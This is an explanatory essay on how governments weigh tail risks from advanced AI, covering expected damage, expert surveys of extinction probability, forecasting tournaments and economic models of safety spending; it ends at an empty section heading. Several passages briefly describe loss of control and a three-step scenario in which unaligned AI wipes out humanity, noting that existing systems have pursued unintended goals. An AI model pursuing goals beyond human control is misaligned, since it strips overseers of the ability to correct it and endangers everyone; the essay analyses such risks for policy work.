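# How policy-makers respond to tail risks from advanced AI: incentives, harm distribution and expected damage

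## What is a tail risk from advanced AI, and what must a policy-maker decide about it?

A tail risk is a possible outcome with low probability and very large harm, such as a pandemic or a financial crash. The name comes from statistics, where a graph of possible losses has a hump of common losses and a thin tail of rare, extreme ones. Since the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, governments have also had to think about tail risks from advanced AI. "Advanced AI" here means general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of work. The companies that train the most capable of these models are called frontier developers.

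A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or very large economic loss, though the threshold varies between laws. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2022, the US Congress wrote a similar distinction into the U.S. Code. It defined "existential risk" as only the potential for human extinction, and "global catastrophic risk" as the risk of events that would significantly harm or set back civilisation worldwide. Congress listed accidental and deliberate threats from emerging technologies alongside nuclear war and asteroid impacts. It also ordered a report on such dangers within a year and every ten years after that, which is a long gap for a technology that changes as fast as AI.

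### How AI could cause a catastrophe

In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, a study for RAND, Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026) name the harms that people fear most as cyberattacks using AI, the use of AI to help make and spread biological weapons, and loss of human control. In a loss of control, AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear way to regain it. Many analysts also include a fault that spreads from a system many people depend on to other systems before anyone can stop it.

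A 1983 incident suggests how a fault might spread. Soviet early-warning satellites falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, chose not to believe the report. *Converging Risks* (2026), a study of AI and global security by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, raises the concern that AI will give people in Petrov's position less time to check an alarm and make them more inclined to trust it.

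As of late 2026, AI systems can write and debug software, find security flaws in it, analyse scientific literature and work through long tasks with little supervision. Criminals and state-linked groups already use such systems in cyberattacks. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological or chemical weapon, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce.

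There is less evidence for loss of control. Based on work published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems did not yet have the capabilities it would require, but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Models have become considerably more capable since then, so that judgement needs regular updating.

### Two hazards

To compare a frequent small harm with a rare huge one, economists calculate expected damage. They multiply the harm of each possible outcome by its probability, then add up the results.

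Suppose a government faces two hazards in the coming year. The first has a 50% chance of costing $100 million, so its expected damage is 0.5 × $100 million, or $50 million. The second has a 0.1% chance of costing $1 trillion, so its expected damage is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion. The second hazard's expected damage is twenty times larger, though it has a 99.9% chance of causing no damage. A government that cared only about expected damage would pay up to $50 million to remove the first and up to $1 billion to remove the second.

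The trillion-dollar loss is much harder to act on. A $200 million programme that halved its chance would reduce expected damage by $500 million, two and a half times what the programme costs. But the chance would fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, so the programme would change the outcome in only one case out of 2,000. In the other 1,999, the disaster either was never going to happen or would happen anyway. Even in the one case where the programme prevented the disaster, voters would see only an ordinary year. By contrast, a $20 million programme that halved the chance of the smaller loss would change the outcome in one year out of four, and after a decade or two officials could show that losses had become less frequent.

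Experience is also a poor guide to whether the 0.1% estimate is right. If the annual chance is 0.1%, a country has a 97% chance of getting through thirty years without the disaster. At 1% a year it has a 74% chance, and at 0.01% a 99.7% chance. Thirty years without the disaster would therefore be unsurprising under all three estimates, yet the expected damage is $10 billion a year under the highest and $100 million under the lowest. These calculations also assume that the annual chance stays the same for thirty years, whereas the risk from AI is expected to change.

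The legal scholar Noam Kolt adds a psychological reason. People, including lawmakers, tend to overlook rare disasters, and conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss whatever seems improbable or is hard to quantify. Kolt calls large-scale AI harms "algorithmic black swans", after the writer Nassim Taleb's term for extreme events that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. The term fits AI a little awkwardly, because many people do predict an AI catastrophe, though they have no probability for it that everyone would accept.

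So far the harm has been stated in dollars, but much of the harm in a catastrophe would be deaths. Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a policy with the money value of what it achieves. To include deaths, governments use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount they will spend to prevent one expected death. For example, a safety rule that lowers the risk of death by 1 in 100,000 for each of a million people prevents ten expected deaths. The lives are called "statistical" because no one can identify which people the rule saved.

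The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) notes that people already weigh their safety when they choose jobs and products, which makes it less strange to put a dollar value on small changes in risk. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. At that rate, the ten deaths come to $142 million, and a 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths has an expected damage of about $1.4 billion. The trillion-dollar loss is equivalent to roughly 70,000 deaths, and COVID-19 killed many times that number.

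### Two ways to be wrong

AI changes quickly, but evidence about its effects takes time to collect. A government that acts early may pay for protection it did not need or entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues call this choice the "evidence dilemma".

The two errors look very different to the public. The table assumes, for simplicity, that the protection works.

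| | No disaster was coming | A disaster was coming |
|---|---|---|
| **The government pays** | A bill, and no disaster (the first error) | A bill, and no disaster |
| **The government waits** | No bill, and no disaster | A disaster (the second error) |

The two outcomes in the top row look the same from outside. In both, the government has spent the money and no disaster has happened, so a minister can't tell whether the spending prevented a catastrophe or was wasted. Waiting also has no visible effect unless the disaster comes. In the example above, a government that turned down the $200 million programme would have made a bad decision, but it would look thrifty in 999 years out of 1,000.

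Some of the harm from the first error is also invisible. AI already has uses in medicine and scientific research, and if needless rules slow it down, nobody can name the patients whom a delayed treatment would have saved. Opponents of early regulation are right to count this loss, although, unlike the spending, it does not appear in any budget.

Past cases offer some evidence on how often governments regulate unnecessarily. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 health and environmental cases that critics had described as false alarms. They found four in which government regulation proved unnecessary: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and measures on saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease. The costs were mainly economic, though the swine flu response also caused some deaths.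 Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced.

The count doesn't quite support that. Many of the other 84 were real risks, but some remain unsettled, and in others no government had regulated, so the study does not show that precaution was right 84 times out of 88. It does suggest that, at least in these fields, people allege needless regulation far more often than they can demonstrate it. Whether the same holds for AI is uncertain, because restricting a technology with so many uses could do far more harm than restricting a sweetener.

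The agency's volume also includes an example of the opposite error, leaded petrol. Many experts warned of the danger to health at an American hearing in 1925, when an equally effective alcohol additive was available, but countries began to phase out the lead only in the 1970s. Lead did its harm gradually, and researchers could measure the levels in people's blood and watch them fall once the phase-out began. A sudden catastrophe would not give governments the same chance to correct themselves.

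### What shapes the response

A government's response to a tail risk depends largely on the estimate of the risk, who would bear the harm, what the decision-maker gains from acting, and timing.

Estimates of the risk depend heavily on what kind of technology people take AI to be. The Federation of American Scientists sorts opinion into three camps. The first regards AI as overhyped and fears that talk of future catastrophe distracts governments from fraud and from systems that do not work. The second sees a powerful but "normal" technology, like electricity, whose dangers come from careless adoption and wider access to harmful capabilities. The third expects systems that could act on their own and exceed human abilities, and thinks even a low chance of extinction may make the risk a top priority. Some people would object to the word "tail" because they think disaster is likely if development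 continues for long enough. Calculating expected damage cannot settle these disagreements, since each camp would use different numbers.

Who bears the harm matters because most of it would fall on people other than those who decide to run the risk. Economists call such a cost an externality. A developer that releases a model too soon collects the revenue, but if the model then helps someone start an epidemic, nearly all the victims will have no connection to the company, and many will be in other countries. Kolt argues that developers therefore have little incentive to install adequate safeguards, and that competition to build the most capable system weakens that incentive further.

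Politicians and officials have an incentive not to act, because the burdens of protection fall during their time in office and the benefit may never be visible to anyone. Competition between countries also discourages action, since a government that fears falling behind a rival will hesitate to slow its own companies down. When Romanosky and colleagues consulted 24 American specialists in early 2025, the panel thought it unlikely that the federal government would adopt comprehensive measures against catastrophic AI risk within five to ten years. Over three rounds of questions, it also grew more sceptical about most of the options. The panel answered before the AI incidents of 2026, after which members of Congress put forward several bills, so its pessimism may have been overdone, though introducing a bill is far from passing a law.

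Timing would be a problem even for a government with a good estimate and every incentive to act. One question the Federation of American Scientists recommends asking about any AI policy is whether the evidence that would change people's minds is likely to arrive before the risk is locked in. Sometimes it is easy to tell when a risk becomes locked in. Once a developer has published an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, nobody can recall it, and evidence of danger found a month later can only help governments prepare for the consequences.

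## How likely do experts think an AI catastrophe is, and can governments rely on their numbers?

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe, so nobody can calculate the chance of one from past accidents. A government that wants a probability has to ask experts for their estimates, which differ enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, who puts it at effectively zero. Surveys and forecasting tournaments give some idea of how opinion is spread between these extremes.

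### Surveys of AI researchers

The most quoted figures come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the autumn 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. All had published in leading AI journals or conferences during the previous year. Many of them answered one of three versions of a question about the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of the human species.

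| What respondents estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes this outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause this outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, even though the second event should be less likely, since losing control of AI is only one way AI could lead to extinction. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so the difference is unlikely to have arisen because gloomier people received the second one. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

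The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. A government that weighted every respondent's estimate equally would use the mean to calculate expected damage, and would get a result about three times as large as if it used the 5% median.

These figures are now old. AI Impacts ran its next round in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%, while the mean rose only about two points, to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% even if few people change their minds. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. The writer Richard Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, concludes from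 this spread that the field cannot agree on anything. Even this round predates the models released in 2025 and 2026.

The survey results also depend on who replies. About 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and 10% in the later round. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about its future, which would push the numbers up. But staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts used to compile its list. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% of whom named existential risk as their main concern. The two results are compatible, since someone can think extinction has a 5% chance and still worry more about fraud.

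A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the organisers of an event at Harvard University asked attendees a nearly identical question, and the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band. That is about ten times the researchers' 5%, although some of the difference may be because the surveys were more than two years apart.

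Individual insiders have given high numbers too. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10% "within the next decade", The Indian Express reported. His estimate is more alarming than a survey median of 10%, because the general survey question has no time limit. Hubinger probably knows more about unreleased models than most survey respondents do. But people often choose to work on AI safety because they already think AI is dangerous, so one safety researcher's view is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. The same caution applies to the interviews in SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind estimates the chance of extinction at 10% or more, and Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI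 and Google DeepMind, puts it at about half. Palisade Research, the non-profit that filmed the interviews, found the interviewees through its own contacts and concedes that they are not representative.

### Forecasting tournaments and panels

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute used a more demanding method, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events such as elections and wars. For several months they made forecasts, explained their reasons and tried to persuade each other. Because nobody could score the forecasts after an extinction, the organisers rewarded people for predicting what the other forecasters would say.

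The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider it the best-run exercise of its kind, though they think its numbers are unreliable. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they report that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the middle half of the experts gave between 0.25% and 12%. The median superforecaster gave 0.38%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less.

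The experts were not a neutral sample, since 42% of them had attended meetups of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Few people on either side changed their minds. The institute later brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI, and their estimates were even further apart. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, according to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Many of their disagreements came from different general views of how the world works, which facts about AI were unlikely to change.

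The tournament closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, so its numbers are mainly of historical interest. The institute now regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. At today's population that is more than 800 million deaths, far short of extinction.

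The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that experts' answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves. In a slow scenario, where AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, the median expert gave a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. In a rapid scenario, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%.

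To get a single number from this, a government would need to know how likely each scenario is. The institute asked experts what share of the panel would later say that the rapid scenario fitted best. Their forecast was 23%, which the institute first reported in a way that made it look like the scenario's probability. It corrected the wording after critics pointed out the difference in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

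The definition of the disaster makes even more difference. When the institute asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, the median expert gave 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. A minister who hears that experts expect "an AI catastrophe" needs to ask how many deaths they mean and by when.

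### How people arrive at a number

Experts who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have no record of similar events to work from and no theory that connects the size of such events with their frequency. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from thousands of earlier crashes. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but they can use records of many small impacts and a physical theory to estimate how often larger ones occur.

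Forecasters can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe by splitting it into steps, estimating the chance of each step assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplying the results. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a Lawfare article by the legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024), lists three steps: people build AI with abilities beyond their own, they fail to align it with human interests, and it wipes them out. Each step has partial precedents. AI already outperforms people at many tasks, existing systems have pursued goals their designers did not intend, and humans have driven less capable species to extinction.

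Suppose one forecaster gives the three steps probabilities of 50%, 20% and 10%, which multiply to 1%. Another gives them 80%, 50% and 50%, which multiply to 20%. The second total is twenty times the first, even though none of the individual estimates sounds extreme and the two forecasters differ by at most a factor of five on any step.

The calculation also leaves out what governments do. Some LEAP forecasters doubted that deaths would ever reach 10% of the population because they expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws first. If a government did nothing because their estimates were low, it would undermine an assumption behind those estimates.

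With so little to base a judgement on, small changes in a question can greatly change the answers. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. Those who first saw the odds of some other unlikely events gave estimates lower by a factor of nearly a million. Researchers used to handling numbers may be less easily swayed, but the way a question is asked affects their answers too. When Grace and colleagues asked how likely machines were to outperform humans at every task by certain years, the answers implied an even chance in 34 years. When they asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach certain levels, the even chance came in 17 years.

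Knowledge of AI safety may also affect experts' estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that many AI experts had little exposure to the field's main ideas, and in the 2023 survey people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher estimates. Studying the danger may convince people that it is real, but people who are already worried are also the most likely to study it, so it is hard to say which explains the higher estimates.

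### The case against using the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction at all. They start from the principle that a state restricting people's freedom owes them a justification they could reasonably accept, and they argue that a probability can't provide one unless the estimate has some basis.

They find no adequate basis for these numbers. The cases that forecasters use for comparison, such as animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no tested theory from which to deduce the answer. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates differ by orders of magnitude even among people who have spent months discussing the question. Averaging these guesses doesn't help if most forecasters share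 the same bias.

Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to argue that track records are a poor guide to which forecasters to trust on rare risks. One forecaster always knows the true probability of an event. Another also knows it but never forecasts below 1%, and so overstates every rarer risk. If the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from zero to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of ranking them correctly under a common scoring rule.

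The number is that large partly because so few of the events are rare. If the exaggerator instead forecast 1,000 events whose true probabilities were spread evenly between zero and 1%, the forecasts would imply ten events but only about five would happen, and the exaggeration would start to show. So a track record can expose people who exaggerate rare risks, if they have forecast enough of them. But extinction forecasts can't be checked this way, because there is no series of extinctions to compare them with, and someone who is good at forecasting bank failures may have no special insight into AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that nobody has a useful track record on extinction.

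They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People go into AI research partly because they believe AI will transform the world, and the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism. The common scoring rule also imposes an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose a higher figure. The scoring argument is weaker than it looks, because someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% should report the average, about 5%, which is also the right figure for calculating expected damage.

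Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor worry about using such numbers in cost-benefit analysis. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% chance of catastrophe seems to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development. They think governments should reject restrictions on development and choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They don't object to forecasts of nearer and more measurable things, such as AI's effect on jobs.

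Their argument shows that an estimate of 5% or 10% is not a measurement, and that a survey median isn't enough on its own to justify a costly law. It doesn't settle whether governments should disregard the estimates altogether.

### Uncertain estimates as evidence

Tokson replies that governments have long acted on dangers they could not quantify precisely, including pandemics, climate change and genetic modification. Tokson also argues that a large part of existing law would be invalid if governments could not limit freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. And when most experts in a field warn of a catastrophe, their opinion is evidence even if they cannot calculate the odds.

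Tokson somewhat overstates that evidence by writing that a majority of AI experts give extinction or its equivalent at least a 10% chance. In the 2023 survey, that was true for only one of the three versions of the question, and only among the 15% who replied. In the later round, it was true for all the answers combined, but by only one percentage point.

For situations like this, Tokson recommends a "maximin" strategy, which means choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. Taken literally, this would require governments to prepare for every disaster anyone can imagine, so Tokson limits it to catastrophes with a "nontrivial" risk. A government needs at least a rough estimate of probability to decide which risks are nontrivial, so maximin does not remove the need for such estimates.

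Tokson does not spell this out, but the reply implies that a government that leaves a risk out of its calculations makes the same choices as one that assumes the risk is zero. Policies that are worthwhile even if the danger is negligible are the ones a government would choose if it believed there was no danger. Zero is also an estimate, and hardly anyone in the surveys can show that it is correct. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a judgement about the probability of something that has never happened.

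Their best defence is the political principle that the burden of proof should fall on whoever wants to restrict freedom. The principle is respectable and many people hold it, but it is not evidence of how likely the catastrophe is.

A government often doesn't need an exact probability to make a decision. The $200 million programme in the earlier example, which would halve the year's chance of a trillion-dollar loss, is worth the money if that chance is above 0.04%, because half of 0.04% of $1 trillion is $200 million. People who put the chance at 0.1% and people who put it at 10% can both support it. A halt to AI development would cost vastly more, so the probability needed to justify it would be much higher, quite possibly in the range where experts disagree most. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is therefore much stronger against a halt than against a modest programme of testing or emergency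 planning.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply from a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, gives another reason to state probabilities: other people can later check who was right. They can't do this for forecasts of extinction, but they have begun to check forecasts of the speed of AI progress.

### Forecasts of progress and forecasts of harm

Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it.

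The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. The median researcher in the December 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward, in about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the prize problems. Todd, whose forecast was bolder than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. They had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and they passed that figure by July.

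Todd's scoring is informal and covers a limited set of questions, including some of Todd's own forecasts. Others have found smaller errors. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The same forecasters were about 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have a large effect on employment or the overall economy. Still, people who were wrong about AI's abilities mostly underestimated them, and superforecasters seem to have noticed. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* found that they raised their expectations of AI's impact on society about twice as much as the experts did between summer 2025 and spring 2026.

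This weakens one reason for preferring the superforecasters' low estimates of catastrophe. If they assumed slow progress, their estimates were partly based on a mistake. The LEAP figures, 10% in the rapid scenario and 2% in the slow one, give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose a government treats these scenarios as the only two possibilities and gives the rapid one a 20% chance. The probability of a catastrophe by 2100 is then 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. If the government raises that 20% to 60% because of the evidence on progress, the probability becomes 6.8%, a little less than double.

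The 10% and the 2% would not change, because Todd scored no forecasts of mass death. Both figures depend on whether people can control very capable AI, whether attackers gain more from it than defenders do, and how governments react to early accidents. Accurately forecasting test scores and revenue is weak evidence of good judgement on those questions, for company leaders as for anyone else. Faster progress may leave less time to prepare, as LEAP forecasters on both sides agreed, but someone who expected fast progress may still think that people will keep control.

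## How much would it be worth paying to reduce the risk?

A government that trusted its estimate of the probability of catastrophe would still have to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk. The best-known attempt to work this out is *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* by the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025). Jones starts with the usual American value of a statistical life, about $10 million. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 per person. American GDP is about $85,000 per person, so eliminating that 1% risk would be worth more than a year's output.

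The $100,000 protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. If the danger lies within the next twenty years, the country can spread the payment over those years. That makes $5,000 per person a year, which Jones rounds down to 5% of GDP.

But $100,000 is the value of eliminating the risk, and nobody knows how to do that. A sensible budget depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk.

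### Jones's formula

In Jones's model, a society divides its income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which either strikes or doesn't at the end of a period of some years. The best division satisfies this equation:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

Here s is the share of income spent on reducing the risk. The value of life is $10 million divided by an average American's yearly consumption of $56,000, or about 180. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones's cautious guess is 0.01, so 1% more spending would lower a 1% risk to 0.9999%. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, and s is also about 1.8%.

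The formula comes from the rule that a society should increase the budget until the last increase costs as much as the risk reduction it buys is worth. With the cautious numbers, a 1% increase in the budget lowers each person's risk of death by one in a million, which is worth $10 at $10 million per life. The society should therefore stop when 1% of the budget is $10 per person, so the whole budget is $1,000 per person, or 1.8% of $56,000. For 330 million Americans, that is $330 billion.

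### The full model

In the full calculation, Jones gives no weight to future generations and assumes that the danger arrives after ten years, with a 1% chance of killing everyone if nobody spends anything on safety. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. One year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, lowering the total risk from 1% to 0.75%, and each further year's GDP would remove half of what was still removable.

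Under these assumptions, the model's best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. The table shows the results when Jones changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5%, not 1% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk, not half | 5.9% |
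| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes four-fifths of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million, not $10 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

The best budget can be smaller when spending is more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove four-fifths of the removable risk, the best budget is smaller than at baseline, because less money is needed to reduce the risk.

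Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between zero and 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

The best budget is zero when even the first dollar saves less than a dollar's worth of life. Either of two changes to the baseline produces this result: lowering the risk to 0.1%, or making spending only a fifth as effective. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction, 0.38% by 2100, is about 0.05% per decade if spread evenly. A government that accepted this estimate and Jones's other assumptions would spend nothing.

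### Ten years of benefits, one year of costs

The baseline result doesn't fit the simple arithmetic Jones starts with. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to about 1.6 years' GDP, or $134,000 per person. In return, each person's risk of death falls by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million per life. Jones also calculates that removing all the removable risk would be worth 60% of one year's GDP, but the baseline spends more than twice that amount to remove only two-thirds of that risk.

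The cause seems to be that the equation compares the safety gained from ten years of spending with the cost of a single year. With all ten years of cost included, the first dollar of the baseline budget buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety, so the best budget is zero. Spending would become worthwhile if the risk were about 2.5% rather than 1%, or if each dollar removed about two and a half times as much risk as Jones assumes. The 8.1% average has the same problem, and correcting it would make the best budget zero in many more than a third of the runs.

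The cautious formula still justifies a budget where the baseline doesn't, provided that the 1.8% is a single payment and not an annual one. A total of $330 billion over ten years is $33 billion a year, about a tenth of 1% of GDP. The results differ because the formula assumes that a 1% increase in spending always has the same proportional effect, which means the first dollars in a small budget have a large effect. In the full model, they have hardly more effect than later ones.

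Jones's headline percentages are therefore too high to use as annual budgets. But the plain arithmetic is enough to support his broader claim that a small chance of mass death can justify large public spending.

### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones uses the pandemic to make such sums seem less outlandish. In 2020 Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3%. They cut back on work, travel and shopping, and the country lost nearly 4% of GDP. Jones suggests that if many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

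The comparison shows that a rich country can give up a few per cent of its income to save lives without collapsing, but it is weaker evidence of how much the country should give up. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. In an earlier study with two colleagues, Jones calculated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether.

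The 0.3% is also close to the share of Americans who died despite everything people did to avoid infection. Those sacrifices prevented other deaths, which a proper comparison would need to count. Much of the lost output also came from people choosing to stay at home, which gave them immediate protection from a disease that was already killing their neighbours, whereas taxpayers who fund AI safety research get no benefit that direct.

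Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, adds in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that it was clear what people were paying for in the pandemic, but it is much less clear what an "investment" in avoiding an AI catastrophe would be. Lashkari suggests climate change as another comparison. The United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting it, though its trends are more predictable than AI's and its damage is easier to describe.

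The economist Judy Chevalier used society's spending on preventing asteroid impacts to infer a much lower value of life, about $750,000. Joshua Gans, an economist who attended the conference where Jones presented the paper, reported her estimate. At $750,000 per life, the cautious formula gives a budget of $75 per person instead of $1,000.

This is hard to interpret. People may really care less about dying in a rare disaster than in a car crash. Or governments may neglect rare disasters, in which case using their past spending to decide how much they should spend would repeat the neglect.

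### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should spend far more on prevention even if future generations don't matter at all. Some advocates of preventing extinction appeal instead to the enormous number of people who might live in the future, a view called longtermism. Shulman and Thornley think this is the wrong argument to put to a democratic government. If the loss of all future generations outweighs everything else, almost any sacrifice by people alive today would be worthwhile for a tiny reduction in the risk, and voters would not put up with a government that acted on this.

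Their calculation covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and use estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord to put the chance of one over the next decade at about 1.85%. They propose a package of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, and assume it would lower this chance by at least 0.1 percentage points.

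If a catastrophe kills at least 5 billion of the world's 9 billion people, an American's chance of dying in it is at least 5 in 9. Lowering the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points therefore lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points. Across 330 million people, that saves 181,500 lives on average. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, so the reduction is worth $1.27 trillion.

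They then reduce this sum because the government pays now and the benefit comes later. At the highest discount rate that American agencies used, 7% a year, a benefit ten years away loses about half its value, so the $1.27 trillion becomes $646 billion, about 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of the benefit would go to Americans who are already alive.

These assumptions are deliberately harsh. Shulman and Thornley actually think the package would lower the risk by 0.5 points, which would make the benefits more than five times the cost. If the calculation also used the department's central value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits would be over 20 times the cost.

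Only about $10 billion of the package is for AI. Most of the money goes on pandemic defences, such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network that checks waste water for new pathogens. The package could pass the test even if the AI part achieved nothing, so the calculation is weak evidence for spending a lot on AI safety. On the same harsh assumptions, the AI part would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

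The case for the pandemic defences is firmer because they would be worth buying even without the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. If a pandemic that bad has a 1% chance of happening each year, cutting the chance to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the defences would cost. They would also help if someone used AI to make a biological weapon, so they are one of the easier ways for a government to reduce AI risk without first settling how likely an AI catastrophe is.

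### Ord's objections

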